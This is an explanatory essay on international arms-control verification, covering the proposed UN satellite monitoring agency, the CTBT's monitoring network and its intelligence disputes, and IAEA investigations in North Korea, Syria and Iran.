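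The last point assumes that the agency would rule on violations, but the French memorandum gave it only the job of collecting, processing and distributing information and helping with investigations. The parties to a treaty could have drawn their own conclusions. The objection still applies to the decision about where to point the satellites, which someone would have had to make. Britain, which was friendlier to the proposal, also asked how members would agree on which regions to watch.

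The second objection concerned access to data. Many members of ISMA would not be parties to the treaties it monitored. If every member could see all the data, some would learn military secrets unrelated to their own obligations. If the agency restricted access, some members would object, and the Americans doubted that it could enforce the restrictions anyway. The experts had no ready answer in 1979 and recommended further study. The Americans had a strong point, given how widely Romania and Spain disagreed.

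The United States also argued that satellite data are hard to interpret without information from many other sources, which ISMA would lack. The experts largely agreed. They said that satellites could not verify the Sea-Bed Treaty at all and could only partly verify the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. In a crisis, too, analysts would often need other evidence to be sure. But the experts still thought that satellites could provide essential early signs of a possible violation, which would have been a large gain for governments with no satellites of their own.

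The Americans suggested that the agency might need as much money as the entire UN. This was a serious objection to the third stage, but the first stage would have been cheap. The United States, one of only two possible suppliers of data for the first stage, opposed that stage for a different reason. It said that an agency without satellites would depend on whatever raw data states selected for it, and that states, implicitly including itself, would not hand over such data because disclosure could weaken their systems and help others cheat.

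Stansfield Turner, director of the CIA at the time, supported the American position in 1978 but later decided it was a mistake. "We wanted exclusive control over the data," he wrote in 1985. He now thought the United States could safely share much of its older satellite technology, since France, India, Japan and others were developing their own satellites. He proposed an agency that would distribute American pictures to other countries. Washington could withhold some pictures to protect its methods, but it would have to release certain information regularly, regardless of whom it embarrassed. Regular releases would have been more credible than occasional briefings, though the United States would still have been the only source.

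### The Soviet objections

The Soviet Union abstained in 1978 and again in 1979, when the General Assembly asked for the full study. It said little in public at first, but Cuba's reply probably reflected the Soviet view. Cuba wanted each disarmament agreement to have its own verification measures, acceptable to the states concerned, and feared that a general agency could delay more effective measures. It also insisted that verification must not interfere in a country's internal affairs.

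In 1982 the Soviet Union objected that ISMA would set up monitoring without any link to actual disarmament, and that the agency's legal nature was still unclear. The first complaint dated from the 1940s, when Moscow began accusing Washington of wanting "control without disarmament," meaning inspectors who would learn Soviet secrets before anyone had given up a weapon. The complaint was mostly wrong about ISMA's treaty work, because the agency could monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed. It was fairer about investigations, which a state could request over any threat to its security, with or without a treaty, though the accused state could refuse.

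The legal complaint was weaker, because the experts had found no rule against the agency and by 1982 the Soviet Union had been photographing other countries from orbit for twenty years. The Americans had also told the UN that verification should suit each agreement and that the parties were best placed to arrange it. Dorn notes how close this was to the Soviet position. Both governments already had the kind of satellite pictures that ISMA would have given to other countries.

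### From the last vote to the Soviet reversal

ISMA was on the provisional agenda of the UN's second special session on disarmament in the summer of 1982, but the delegates never discussed its substance. Some support was also weakening. The Netherlands still praised the French initiative but now doubted that all nations would accept such indiscriminate collection of information.

France tried again that autumn with a resolution that asked the Secretary-General to report on practical arrangements for the agency. It had 34 sponsors, including eight NATO members and one Warsaw Pact member, Romania. On December 9, 1982, the General Assembly adopted it by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted against it, and the United States abstained.

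In October 1983 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar replied that the General Assembly would have to decide on a process and a legal framework. Someone would have to organize treaty negotiations, and no government took this on. The large majority at the UN that could request studies had no power to make either superpower share its photographs.

Canada explored a more limited approach. Its foreign ministry paid the Canadian company Spar Aerospace to study two satellites, called PAXSAT, that could be built with technology from outside the superpowers. PAXSAT A, which the company finished studying in 1985, would have inspected other satellites for weapons. It would have weighed almost 4.5 tonnes, including 3 tonnes of fuel for changing orbit to reach its targets. A satellite's shape, orbit and antennas reveal much about its purpose, and the engineers thought that disguising a weapon would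 be difficult and expensive.

PAXSAT B, which Canadian researchers studied in 1986, would have watched tanks and troops in Europe every day. They calculated that its camera could detect a tank at a resolution of 2 meters but would need 25 centimeters to identify it. Each PAXSAT was meant for a particular kind of treaty, which answered the objection that ISMA would monitor without a treaty. But this meant the satellites had no purpose until the superpowers and others agreed on the treaties, and Canada built neither satellite.

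In 1988 the Six Nation Initiative (Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania) proposed a multilateral verification system at the UN. The non-aligned countries took up the idea in 1989.

The Soviet Union had changed its position by then. Gorbachev said in 1986 that it would accept even the most radical forms of national or international verification, and in 1988 it proposed an international monitoring and verification agency. *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law* (Ushioda, 1992) discusses one of the Soviet proposals from this period as a "resurrected ISMA." The United States still opposed new international bodies of this kind. Only the United States and Grenada voted against a General Assembly paragraph asking governments for their views on cooperation in space, including possible new machinery.

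### Why no agency resulted

Hashimoto gives the simplest explanation, which is that in 1978 only the United States and the Soviet Union had the technical capacity for such an agency, so it could not exist without their support. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian official who worked on verification, also blamed the high cost and the difficulty of deciding who should receive the data.

These problems made one another worse. The cheap version of ISMA needed images from the superpowers, and the independent version needed a great deal of money. The countries most able to pay were in Western Europe, and they could get more from their own satellites, whose pictures they would not have to share with the whole UN. In 1993 the Western European Union, a defense organization, opened a satellite center for its members. Commercial companies eventually sold other countries much better pictures than civilian satellites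 could take in 1978. But buying pictures does not give governments what Austria and Sweden had hoped for, a share in deciding what an international agency should watch.

ISMA might have disappointed them anyway. Ushioda, who supported the agency, expected it to play only an "auxiliary role" in verifying treaties, and the UN experts thought that satellites would usually need help from other methods. A modest processing center could still have trained analysts from many countries, built up an archive and given smaller states some basis for judging a superpower's claims. Governments eventually created a shared network to monitor nuclear tests, which they could detect with seismometers that cost far less than satellites.

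## The nuclear test ban: a shared sensor network beside national intelligence

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. One remaining dispute was how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled some doubtful cases, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept rather than on a technical calculation.

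They never closed the gap. The treaty they signed with Britain that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. The three countries left verification to their own intelligence services, as Johnson (1996) explains in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*. The Soviet Union continued testing underground until 1990, and the United States until 1992.

Formal negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature on September 24, 1996, prohibits any nuclear explosion, however small. To verify compliance, member states share data from the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of stations, and each state may also use whatever its own satellites and other sensors detect. The negotiators agreed on the main parts of the network fairly early, but they argued about national intelligence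 until the last months.

### How smaller states helped design the network

Smaller countries had more influence on test-ban monitoring than on satellite monitoring because many of them had good seismologists. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic data. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired it from 1982 until the treaty was finished. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and started a third in 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas that the treaty later adopted.

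Other countries shaped the political side. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account by a consortium of disarmament groups, describes how Peter Marshall of Britain coordinated the talks on the network, Australia and Iran wrote complete model treaties, and a Moroccan ambassador drafted the plan for the governing council. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands chaired the negotiations in 1996 and wrote the final compromises.

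Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted the IAEA to run the new system. The United States and China strongly opposed this, and the negotiators chose to create a separate Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. Until the treaty enters into force, a preparatory commission does the organization's work, and almost everyone calls the commission the CTBTO too.

### The stations and their data

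The complete network has 321 stations:

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, with data sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in the ground, with data sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, radioactive gases |

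Sixteen laboratories analyze samples from the radionuclide stations. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) explains that the underwater sound network needs far fewer stations than the seismic network because sound weakens far less in water than seismic waves do in rock. Its 11 stations can cover most of the world's oceans. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations on coasts and islands that detect sound waves when they hit the shore. Even these five, which are cheaper, can detect a few pounds of TNT exploding underwater several thousand kilometers away.

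An infrasound station consists of several very sensitive pressure gauges one to three kilometers apart. Winds affect how far infrasound travels, so the station's sensitivity changes with the seasons.

Only the radionuclide stations can show directly that an explosion was nuclear. A blower draws at least 500 cubic meters of air an hour through a paper filter for a day, and a detector then measures the gamma rays from the trapped dust. The mixture of radioactive isotopes can show whether they came from a reactor or a bomb. Some stations can also detect radioactive xenon, which is more likely than dust to escape from an underground test because it hardly reacts with anything. The wind can take two weeks to carry the material to a station, and analysts need weather models to estimate where it came from.

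Host countries own and operate the stations. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which issues an automatic list of events within about two hours and later a version checked by human analysts. Members can also get the raw data. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, also lets a state ask the center to help it analyze a particular event and build its own capacity to process the data. This help matters to a country with few seismologists, which could not check an American or Russian claim with raw data alone.

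The center screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, but it does not accuse anyone of testing. The protocol leaves the final judgment on every event to the member states.

### How seismologists locate and identify an event

An earthquake or underground explosion sends out compression waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, and slower shear waves, which shake it from side to side. In the upper crust, their typical speeds are about 6 and 3.5 kilometers a second. At a station *d* kilometers away, the shear waves arrive *d*/3.5 − *d*/6 seconds after the compression waves, so each second of delay means about 8.4 kilometers of distance. A 20-second delay puts the event somewhere on a circle around the station with a radius of roughly 170 kilometers. Circles from two stations usually cross at two points, and a third station's circle identifies the right one.

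A computer tries different places, depths and times for the event until the predicted arrival times match the recorded ones as closely as possible. More than half of the primary stations also measure the direction a wave comes from. They are arrays of 9 to 25 detectors spread over several kilometers, so a wave reaches some detectors slightly before others. The main source of error is that waves travel faster in some rocks than in others, so seismologists calibrate the stations with events at known locations.

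Analysts next decide what caused the event. If it happened hundreds of kilometers underground, it wasn't a bomb, because nobody can put one that deep. Otherwise, for larger events, they compare surface waves with waves that traveled through the Earth's interior, a method that was already standard during the Cold War. Surface waves from a small event may be too weak to measure, so analysts instead compare compression and shear waves recorded nearby. An explosion pushes outward on all sides and mostly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves.

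The network was about 60 percent complete when North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006. According to Aust and colleagues, more than ten seismic stations detected the test, and the center located it to within 5 kilometers. The magnitude was about 4.0, equivalent to roughly 1,000 tonnes of TNT in hard rock. About two weeks later, the station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of xenon that matched the time and place of the test. American aircraft flying near North Korea reportedly found radioactive material too. The network also detected all five of North Korea's later tests.

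A more careful tester could try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Digging the cavity is difficult, and becomes much harder as the size of the explosion increases. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that, with the network complete, nobody could confidently hide an underground test of more than 1,000 or 2,000 tonnes. But a country with long experience might be able to hide some smaller tests.

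### The dispute over national intelligence

The United States wanted governments to be able to use any relevant evidence when they asked for an inspection. A cheating government could study a public network and design a test to stay just below its detection limits, but it would not know the limits of secret sensors. Russia and most Western and Eastern European governments broadly agreed with the US position, though Russia opposed the use of spies and other human sources.

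China, Pakistan and India at first opposed any use of national means, complaining mainly that only a few countries had them. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that using such evidence to trigger inspections would put most states in "an extremely unequal position." Pakistan's foreign minister warned that the information could be "subjective, selective and unreliable." There was some basis for these fears. Johnson writes that in the first half of 1996, American media accused India, China, Pakistan and Russia in turn of suspicious activities related to nuclear testing or other treaty violations. The stories reportedly came from American intelligence, and nobody publicly corroborated them.

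The opponents also worried that a treaty accepting all "national technical means" might set a precedent by making espionage by richer countries look legitimate. The term could refer to spy satellites and intercepted messages as well as seismometers outside the shared network, and some governments feared it would come to include informers.

China and Pakistan proposed an alternative in which the shared network would have its own satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The idea resembled the satellite agency France proposed in 1978 and failed partly for the same reason. Most delegations thought satellite data would be useful but did not want to pay for satellites.

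Many non-aligned countries wanted to limit the abuse of national evidence rather than ban it. The best compromise came from Australia and France.

 

Under the Australian and French plan, an inspection requested on the basis of network data would have gone ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted to stop it. A request based only on national intelligence would have needed two-thirds to vote in favor. This would have rewarded governments for bringing evidence that everyone could check, without making them ignore a satellite picture of a real test. Iran wanted to allow requests based only on network data, and South Africa suggested that the new organization evaluate national evidence itself.

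The United States rejected all these ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker." Its negotiators were thinking partly of the Senate. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that they would not certify the treaty as verifiable unless they could use their own evidence freely. Ramaker gave the Americans most of what they wanted, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

China eventually accepted national evidence and concentrated on making inspections harder to approve. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected, while China wanted to require a two-thirds vote in favor. Ramaker's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority in favor, or 26 of 51 members. Sha made clear that China could not sign on those terms, and in August the United States agreed to 30 votes.

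### What Article IV allows

Article IV of the treaty contains the resulting bargain. Paragraph 4 gives all parties an equal right to verification, whatever their technical and financial means. Paragraph 5 lets any state use information it obtains through NTM in line with the principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States." Paragraph 6, much like the missile treaties, forbids interference with either the shared network or NTM, but it lets states protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

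Under paragraph 37, a government may base a request for an inspection on network data, on "any relevant technical information" from its own NTM, or on both. The word "technical" is probably the most important limit. It seems to rule out a request based only on an informer's report, but the treaty never mentions espionage or defines NTM. The Russians understood the treaty's reference to international law to exclude spying.

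When China signed the treaty, it opposed the abuse of verification rights, "including the use of espionage or human intelligence," to infringe its sovereignty, according to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. China was making a political objection to espionage, not defining NTM to exclude it. Iran went further, declaring that NTM should not include information from espionage or human intelligence, and that states should phase out NTM altogether as the network improved. Neither statement changes the treaty, which does not allow reservations to its articles. Nor does either clearly settle the status of intercepted communications, which are technical intelligence but may also involve spying.

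A government that wants an inspection has to give the council the data behind its request. Under the missile treaties, by contrast, Washington could accuse Moscow without showing other countries anything. The council must decide within 96 hours, and no country has a veto. A request needs 30 votes in favor however many members take part, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it.

The distribution of seats makes the required 30 votes hard to get. North America and Western Europe have 10 seats and Eastern Europe has 7, so even if all 17 supported an American request, it would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Most countries in those regions have little intelligence of their own to check the American evidence against, so they would have good reason to ask whether the shared network had recorded anything.

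Some countries still have a better chance of a council seat than others. When regions fill a third of their seats, they consider how many monitoring stations a country has, how much expertise it has and how much it pays. This helps the nuclear powers keep their places. One seat in each region rotates alphabetically so that no country can be shut out forever.

An inspection must begin within nine days of the request and can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers. Inspectors can look for aftershocks, sample the air and soil, search for underground cavities, and, if the council approves, drill for radioactive material. The inspected state cannot refuse the visit, but it can restrict access to sensitive places. The council can penalize a government that makes a frivolous request.

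### The Kara Sea, August 1997

The first serious test of the compromise came less than a year after the signing. On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had conducted many of its nuclear tests. American intelligence had noticed activity at the Russian test site around the same time, and some officials suspected an explosion. Newspapers reported the suspicion before the end of the month. Russia denied conducting a test.

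Seismologists soon located the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometers from the test site. Its magnitude was about 3.5. It had produced the strong shear waves typical of an earthquake, and a smaller event that looked like an aftershock followed in nearly the same place about four hours later. In November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity on Novaya Zemlya.

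Open seismic data did better than national intelligence in this case. Satellites could show activity at the test site, but not that it had caused the tremor. Seismologists outside government could calculate the tremor's location themselves and challenge the official suspicion. They could do this even though the event was weaker than North Korea's 2006 test, because good stations were nearby.

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could still have used its satellite evidence to request an inspection. But the other council members would have had the seismic data too, and it is hard to imagine 30 of them voting to search a test site over an event under the sea.

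### The allegation against China, 2026

The second case was harder. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said China was preparing tests equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

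According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang. He said the signal looked like a single explosion rather than an earthquake or mining. The United States alleged that China had used decoupling to hide the test.

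Makanchi is one of the primary stations in the shared network, so the main evidence the United States made public was not secret. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, confirmed that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart." But he said they were far below the level, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, at which the network could confidently identify a cause.

Magnitude is logarithmic, so the difference of 1.25 between the 2020 event and North Korea's 2006 test means that the 2020 event's recorded waves were very roughly 18 times weaker. By the usual rules of thumb, an ordinary underground explosion of a few tonnes or tens of tonnes could produce a signal this small. A well-decoupled test of several hundred tonnes or a minor earthquake might produce a similar signal.

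China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusation "completely groundless," citing Floyd's first statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That goes too far, because the network could not rule out a test so small, even though it had not confirmed one. The American case was also incomplete, since a faint signal at one station does not prove that China set off a nuclear device. Yeaw acknowledged that some governments might not trust American assessments and said he believed more information would follow.

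The network recorded the events and gave every member an independent basis for judging the claim, but it could not settle whether the claim was true. American intelligence may have been able to add a good deal of evidence, such as satellite pictures of tunneling, intercepted messages or air samples. National means are most valuable for tests this small, where the shared network can record an event but cannot identify its cause. But Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected non-aligned countries to refuse to criticize China on the basis of American claims, which suggests that Washington would have struggled to find the 30 votes needed for an inspection.

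No such vote was possible, because the treaty was not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that nine of these ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 179 ratifications in all, but it could not enter into force without those nine.

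The stations operate anyway, and their data still reach the members. But the United States could not use the treaty's formal procedure to demand an explanation from China within 48 hours, and the CTBTO could not send inspectors. Inspectors who arrived quickly might have detected aftershocks or short-lived radioactive gases. Most of that evidence would have disappeared by 2026, but the cavity left by a nuclear explosion stays highly radioactive for decades, and drilling might still find it.

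Some of this could happen without the treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira suggest that the nuclear powers hold consultations and take confidence-building measures at their former test sites. The United States made a similar offer in June 2023, for reciprocal observation at its Nevada site. Neither China nor Russia responded, according to research papers published by the CTBTO (2026).

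## The IAEA and intelligence from member states: North Korea, Syria and Iran

A seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from the other side of the world, but no instrument can detect stored plutonium from that far away. To find out whether a country is preparing to build a bomb, inspectors have to visit the places where it makes and keeps nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed to let the IAEA do this. Most of them rely on the agency to check their neighbors.

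The agency's safeguards resemble a financial audit. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved any of it. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms and inspectors find 92, the state has to explain the missing 8. But an audit of declared plants does not reveal a plant the state never reported, because inspectors have no reason to go there.

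After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret weapons program in Iraq, and the IAEA began to look harder for undeclared work in other countries. It needed help because it has no satellites or spies and cannot intercept communications. Its analysts can read scientific journals and trade data, and for about 25 years they have also bought commercial satellite images, but they first have to know where to look. A government with a good intelligence service can tell them which building to examine, or which company sold the pumps inside it. Under the agency's statute, members are asked for whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member," so the agency cannot demand what a government prefers to keep.

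### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. In May it sent the IAEA a first report on its nuclear material. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, described what followed in a briefing to the UN Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) published. North Korea listed an almost finished plant at Yongbyon, the Radiochemical Laboratory, for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It said it had extracted plutonium at the plant only once, in 1990, when it obtained a small quantity from damaged fuel rods.

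Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from its extraction. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so the samples should match if they came from the same fuel. Chemists can also estimate when the plutonium was extracted. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and extraction removes the americium that has already formed. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, which is about 5 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. Different ratios therefore point to different extractions.

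The plutonium and waste samples did not match. The waste implied that North Korea had extracted plutonium it had not declared, and the declared plutonium implied that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times rather than once.

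North Korea had let the inspectors take samples freely. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations from PNNL, an American national laboratory, former agency staff recall that the North Koreans did not realize how much inspectors could learn from a smear taken from a wall or bench. The agency had acquired the technique so recently, through its work in Iraq, that it had not had time to tell its members about it.

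The agency could show from its own samples that the declaration was wrong, although American laboratories reportedly did some of the most delicate measurements. It could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms. To find out, it needed the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the council that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide.

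### What the satellite pictures added

American intelligence told the agency where the waste might be. In September 1992, two agency officials visited two suspected sites at Yongbyon. They ruled out one as unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-story building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures from different stages of its construction later showed a lower story, which landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a waste store.

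Other pictures, taken that fall, showed the North Koreans covering another site with earth. They had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste store the agency knew from Iraq.

The pictures gave the agency two places to search and good reason to think North Korea was concealing them, but they did not prove that either place held waste or help estimate the amount of plutonium. On February 9, 1993, Blix requested a "special inspection" of both sites. The standard safeguards agreement allows such inspections, but the agency had never asked for one at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military.

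Later that month, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, met in closed session. The staff explained the mismatch in the samples and showed the governors the satellite pictures. One of the former inspectors recalls that the Board had never seen such a presentation, because its earlier meetings had consisted of discussion and prepared statements. The Board backed the request without a vote.

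Board members without satellites could for once see the pictures behind an American suspicion, but they had no independent pictures to compare them with. North Korea took advantage of this. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore information about where to look.

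On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and argued that an inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy. The charge of fabrication was weak, because forged pictures would not have explained the samples, and North Korea could have exposed a forgery by letting inspectors look under the floor. The complaint about espionage was stronger, since inspecting a site chosen from American photographs could confirm or correct what American intelligence agencies believed about it. The IAEA offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, but North Korea refused to discuss a special inspection at all.

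The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June after talks with the United States, but it left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency was never able to sample the two sites.

### The destroyed building in Syria

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel had shared its evidence about the building with the United States months before, but neither government told the IAEA. American officials informed the agency only on April 24, 2008. Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor* reports that ElBaradei, Blix's successor as director general, got the news by telephone. The officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating against Israel. In *Statement by IAEA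 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), ElBaradei deplored the delay and said that Israel's use of force undermined the verification process.

Syria cleared and leveled the site within seven weeks of the bombing, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Workers took away much of the equipment and buried the rest, so there was little left to inspect when inspectors arrived in June 2008, nine months after the attack. Syria did not let them return for years.

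The inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Some reactors use very pure graphite, but these graphite particles were too small to test for purity. Syria claimed that the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because of the shape and distribution of the uranium particles, but could not establish where they had come from. Israel knew which munitions it had used but provided no additional information.

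If Washington had told the agency before the attack, inspectors could at least have asked to see the building while it was still standing. Syria might well have refused, as North Korea had. But the agency could then have confronted Syria while the evidence still existed, and watched the site with commercial satellites.

The agency instead had to check the intelligence against whatever else it could find:

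- Commercial pictures from 2001 to 2007 gave the building's dimensions, which were similar to those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.
- Two member states supplied pictures taken soon after the bombing. They showed what looked like heavy shielding, a large central hall and a pond for used fuel. The agency bought a radar image from the same period, and it was consistent with their pictures as far as its resolution allowed.
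- Pumps at the river could supply enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and a pipe led from the building back to the river. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant about 5 kilometers away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.

The radar image is the best example here of independent checking, because the agency chose and paid for it, and neither of the governments that had supplied pictures could have altered it. The intelligence also linked three other places to the reactor, but Syria refused access to them, and the agency said it could not assess them.

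In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that safeguards can never provide absolute proof and that inspectors must draw reasonable inferences. Yukiya Amano, by then the director general, told the Board, "We had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*). On June 9, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

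### What the inspectors found after Assad

The agency got much better evidence once Syria began to cooperate. In 2024 it took samples at the three related sites, and after President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, the new government promised unrestricted access. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that the samples from one of the three sites contained many particles of processed uranium. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making reactor fuel.

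In July 2026, Syria told the agency about another site. American officials reportedly said it held yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. But inspectors found natural uranium metal, which Internazionale's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) puts at about 73 tonnes in total, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly a full load of fuel for a reactor of that size. Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

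The Board voted unanimously on September 9 to end the investigation (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*). The 2008 intelligence had been right about the reactor and at least one of the other sites. But for 18 years, including a long civil war, most governments did not know that Syria was storing enough fuel for a reactor. An earlier warning might not have led inspectors to the fuel, but they would have had a better chance of finding it while the project's buildings and staff were still in place.

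The American allegation that North Korea helped with the reactor remains open. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, said nobody was currently asking him to look into it further.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The main evidence about Iran's suspected weapons work consisted of documents, not buildings, which leave traces that an inspector can measure. In 2005, the United States showed the agency part of a collection that became known as the "alleged studies." The documents described a project to make a uranium compound called green salt, tests of high explosives, and a redesign of a missile's nose to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. Inspectors had been investigating Iran's secret enrichment program since 2003, but enrichment can also make fuel for power stations, whereas the documents, if genuine, described work on a bomb.

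Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer them properly without the originals. The agency had some sympathy. It reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies, and it repeatedly asked the governments concerned to let it share more. Without originals, Iran could not examine the paper, signatures or file histories for signs of forgery. But it could still have answered many of the questions by letting inspectors interview the people named in the documents and visit the workshops where they had supposedly worked.

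In November 2011, the IAEA (2011) explained its suspicions in an annex to its regular report on Iran. According to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011), it had received material from ten member states and from a foreign scientist who had worked on the program. The agency concluded that Iran had done several kinds of work relevant to a nuclear explosive between the late 1990s and 2003, but it was less certain about what had continued after that.

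The IAEA (2015) later explained that it had checked whether the accounts agreed on the technical details, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. It had also compared them with what it knew about Iran's program from its own work and from Iran. On this basis it considered the information "overall, credible."

These were sensible tests. A forger would have had to avoid contradicting details that only Iran and the inspectors knew. But agreement between sources counts for much less if they are not independent. Intelligence services trade reports, so several governments may unknowingly have passed on the same original story, and the agency could not always trace where each had got it. A forger with good intelligence would also have used real names and dates.

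The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, was more cautious than some of the accusations. It found that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003 and had done some work later, but that none of this had gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009. It also judged the green salt design technically flawed and inferior to what Iran's declared program already had. This should have made readers wary of assuming that "overall, credible" applied equally to every document, although real weapons programs also contain flawed designs.

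### The dispute over intelligence, 2012 to 2014

The 2011 report appeared while the agency was changing how it planned inspections. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the limits on routine inspection depend mainly on how much nuclear material a facility handles. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors can spend up to 30 × √*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the amount of material in "effective kilograms," a unit that reflects the material's usefulness for weapons. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days. The rule is the same whether or not a country is under suspicion, so countries with large civilian industries received much of the inspection effort.

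The agency proposed to consider each state as a whole. It would use everything it knew about a state, including information from other governments, to decide what to inspect and how often. Some members feared that this would let intelligence agencies influence routine inspections and asked for an explanation. The IAEA's secretariat replied with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

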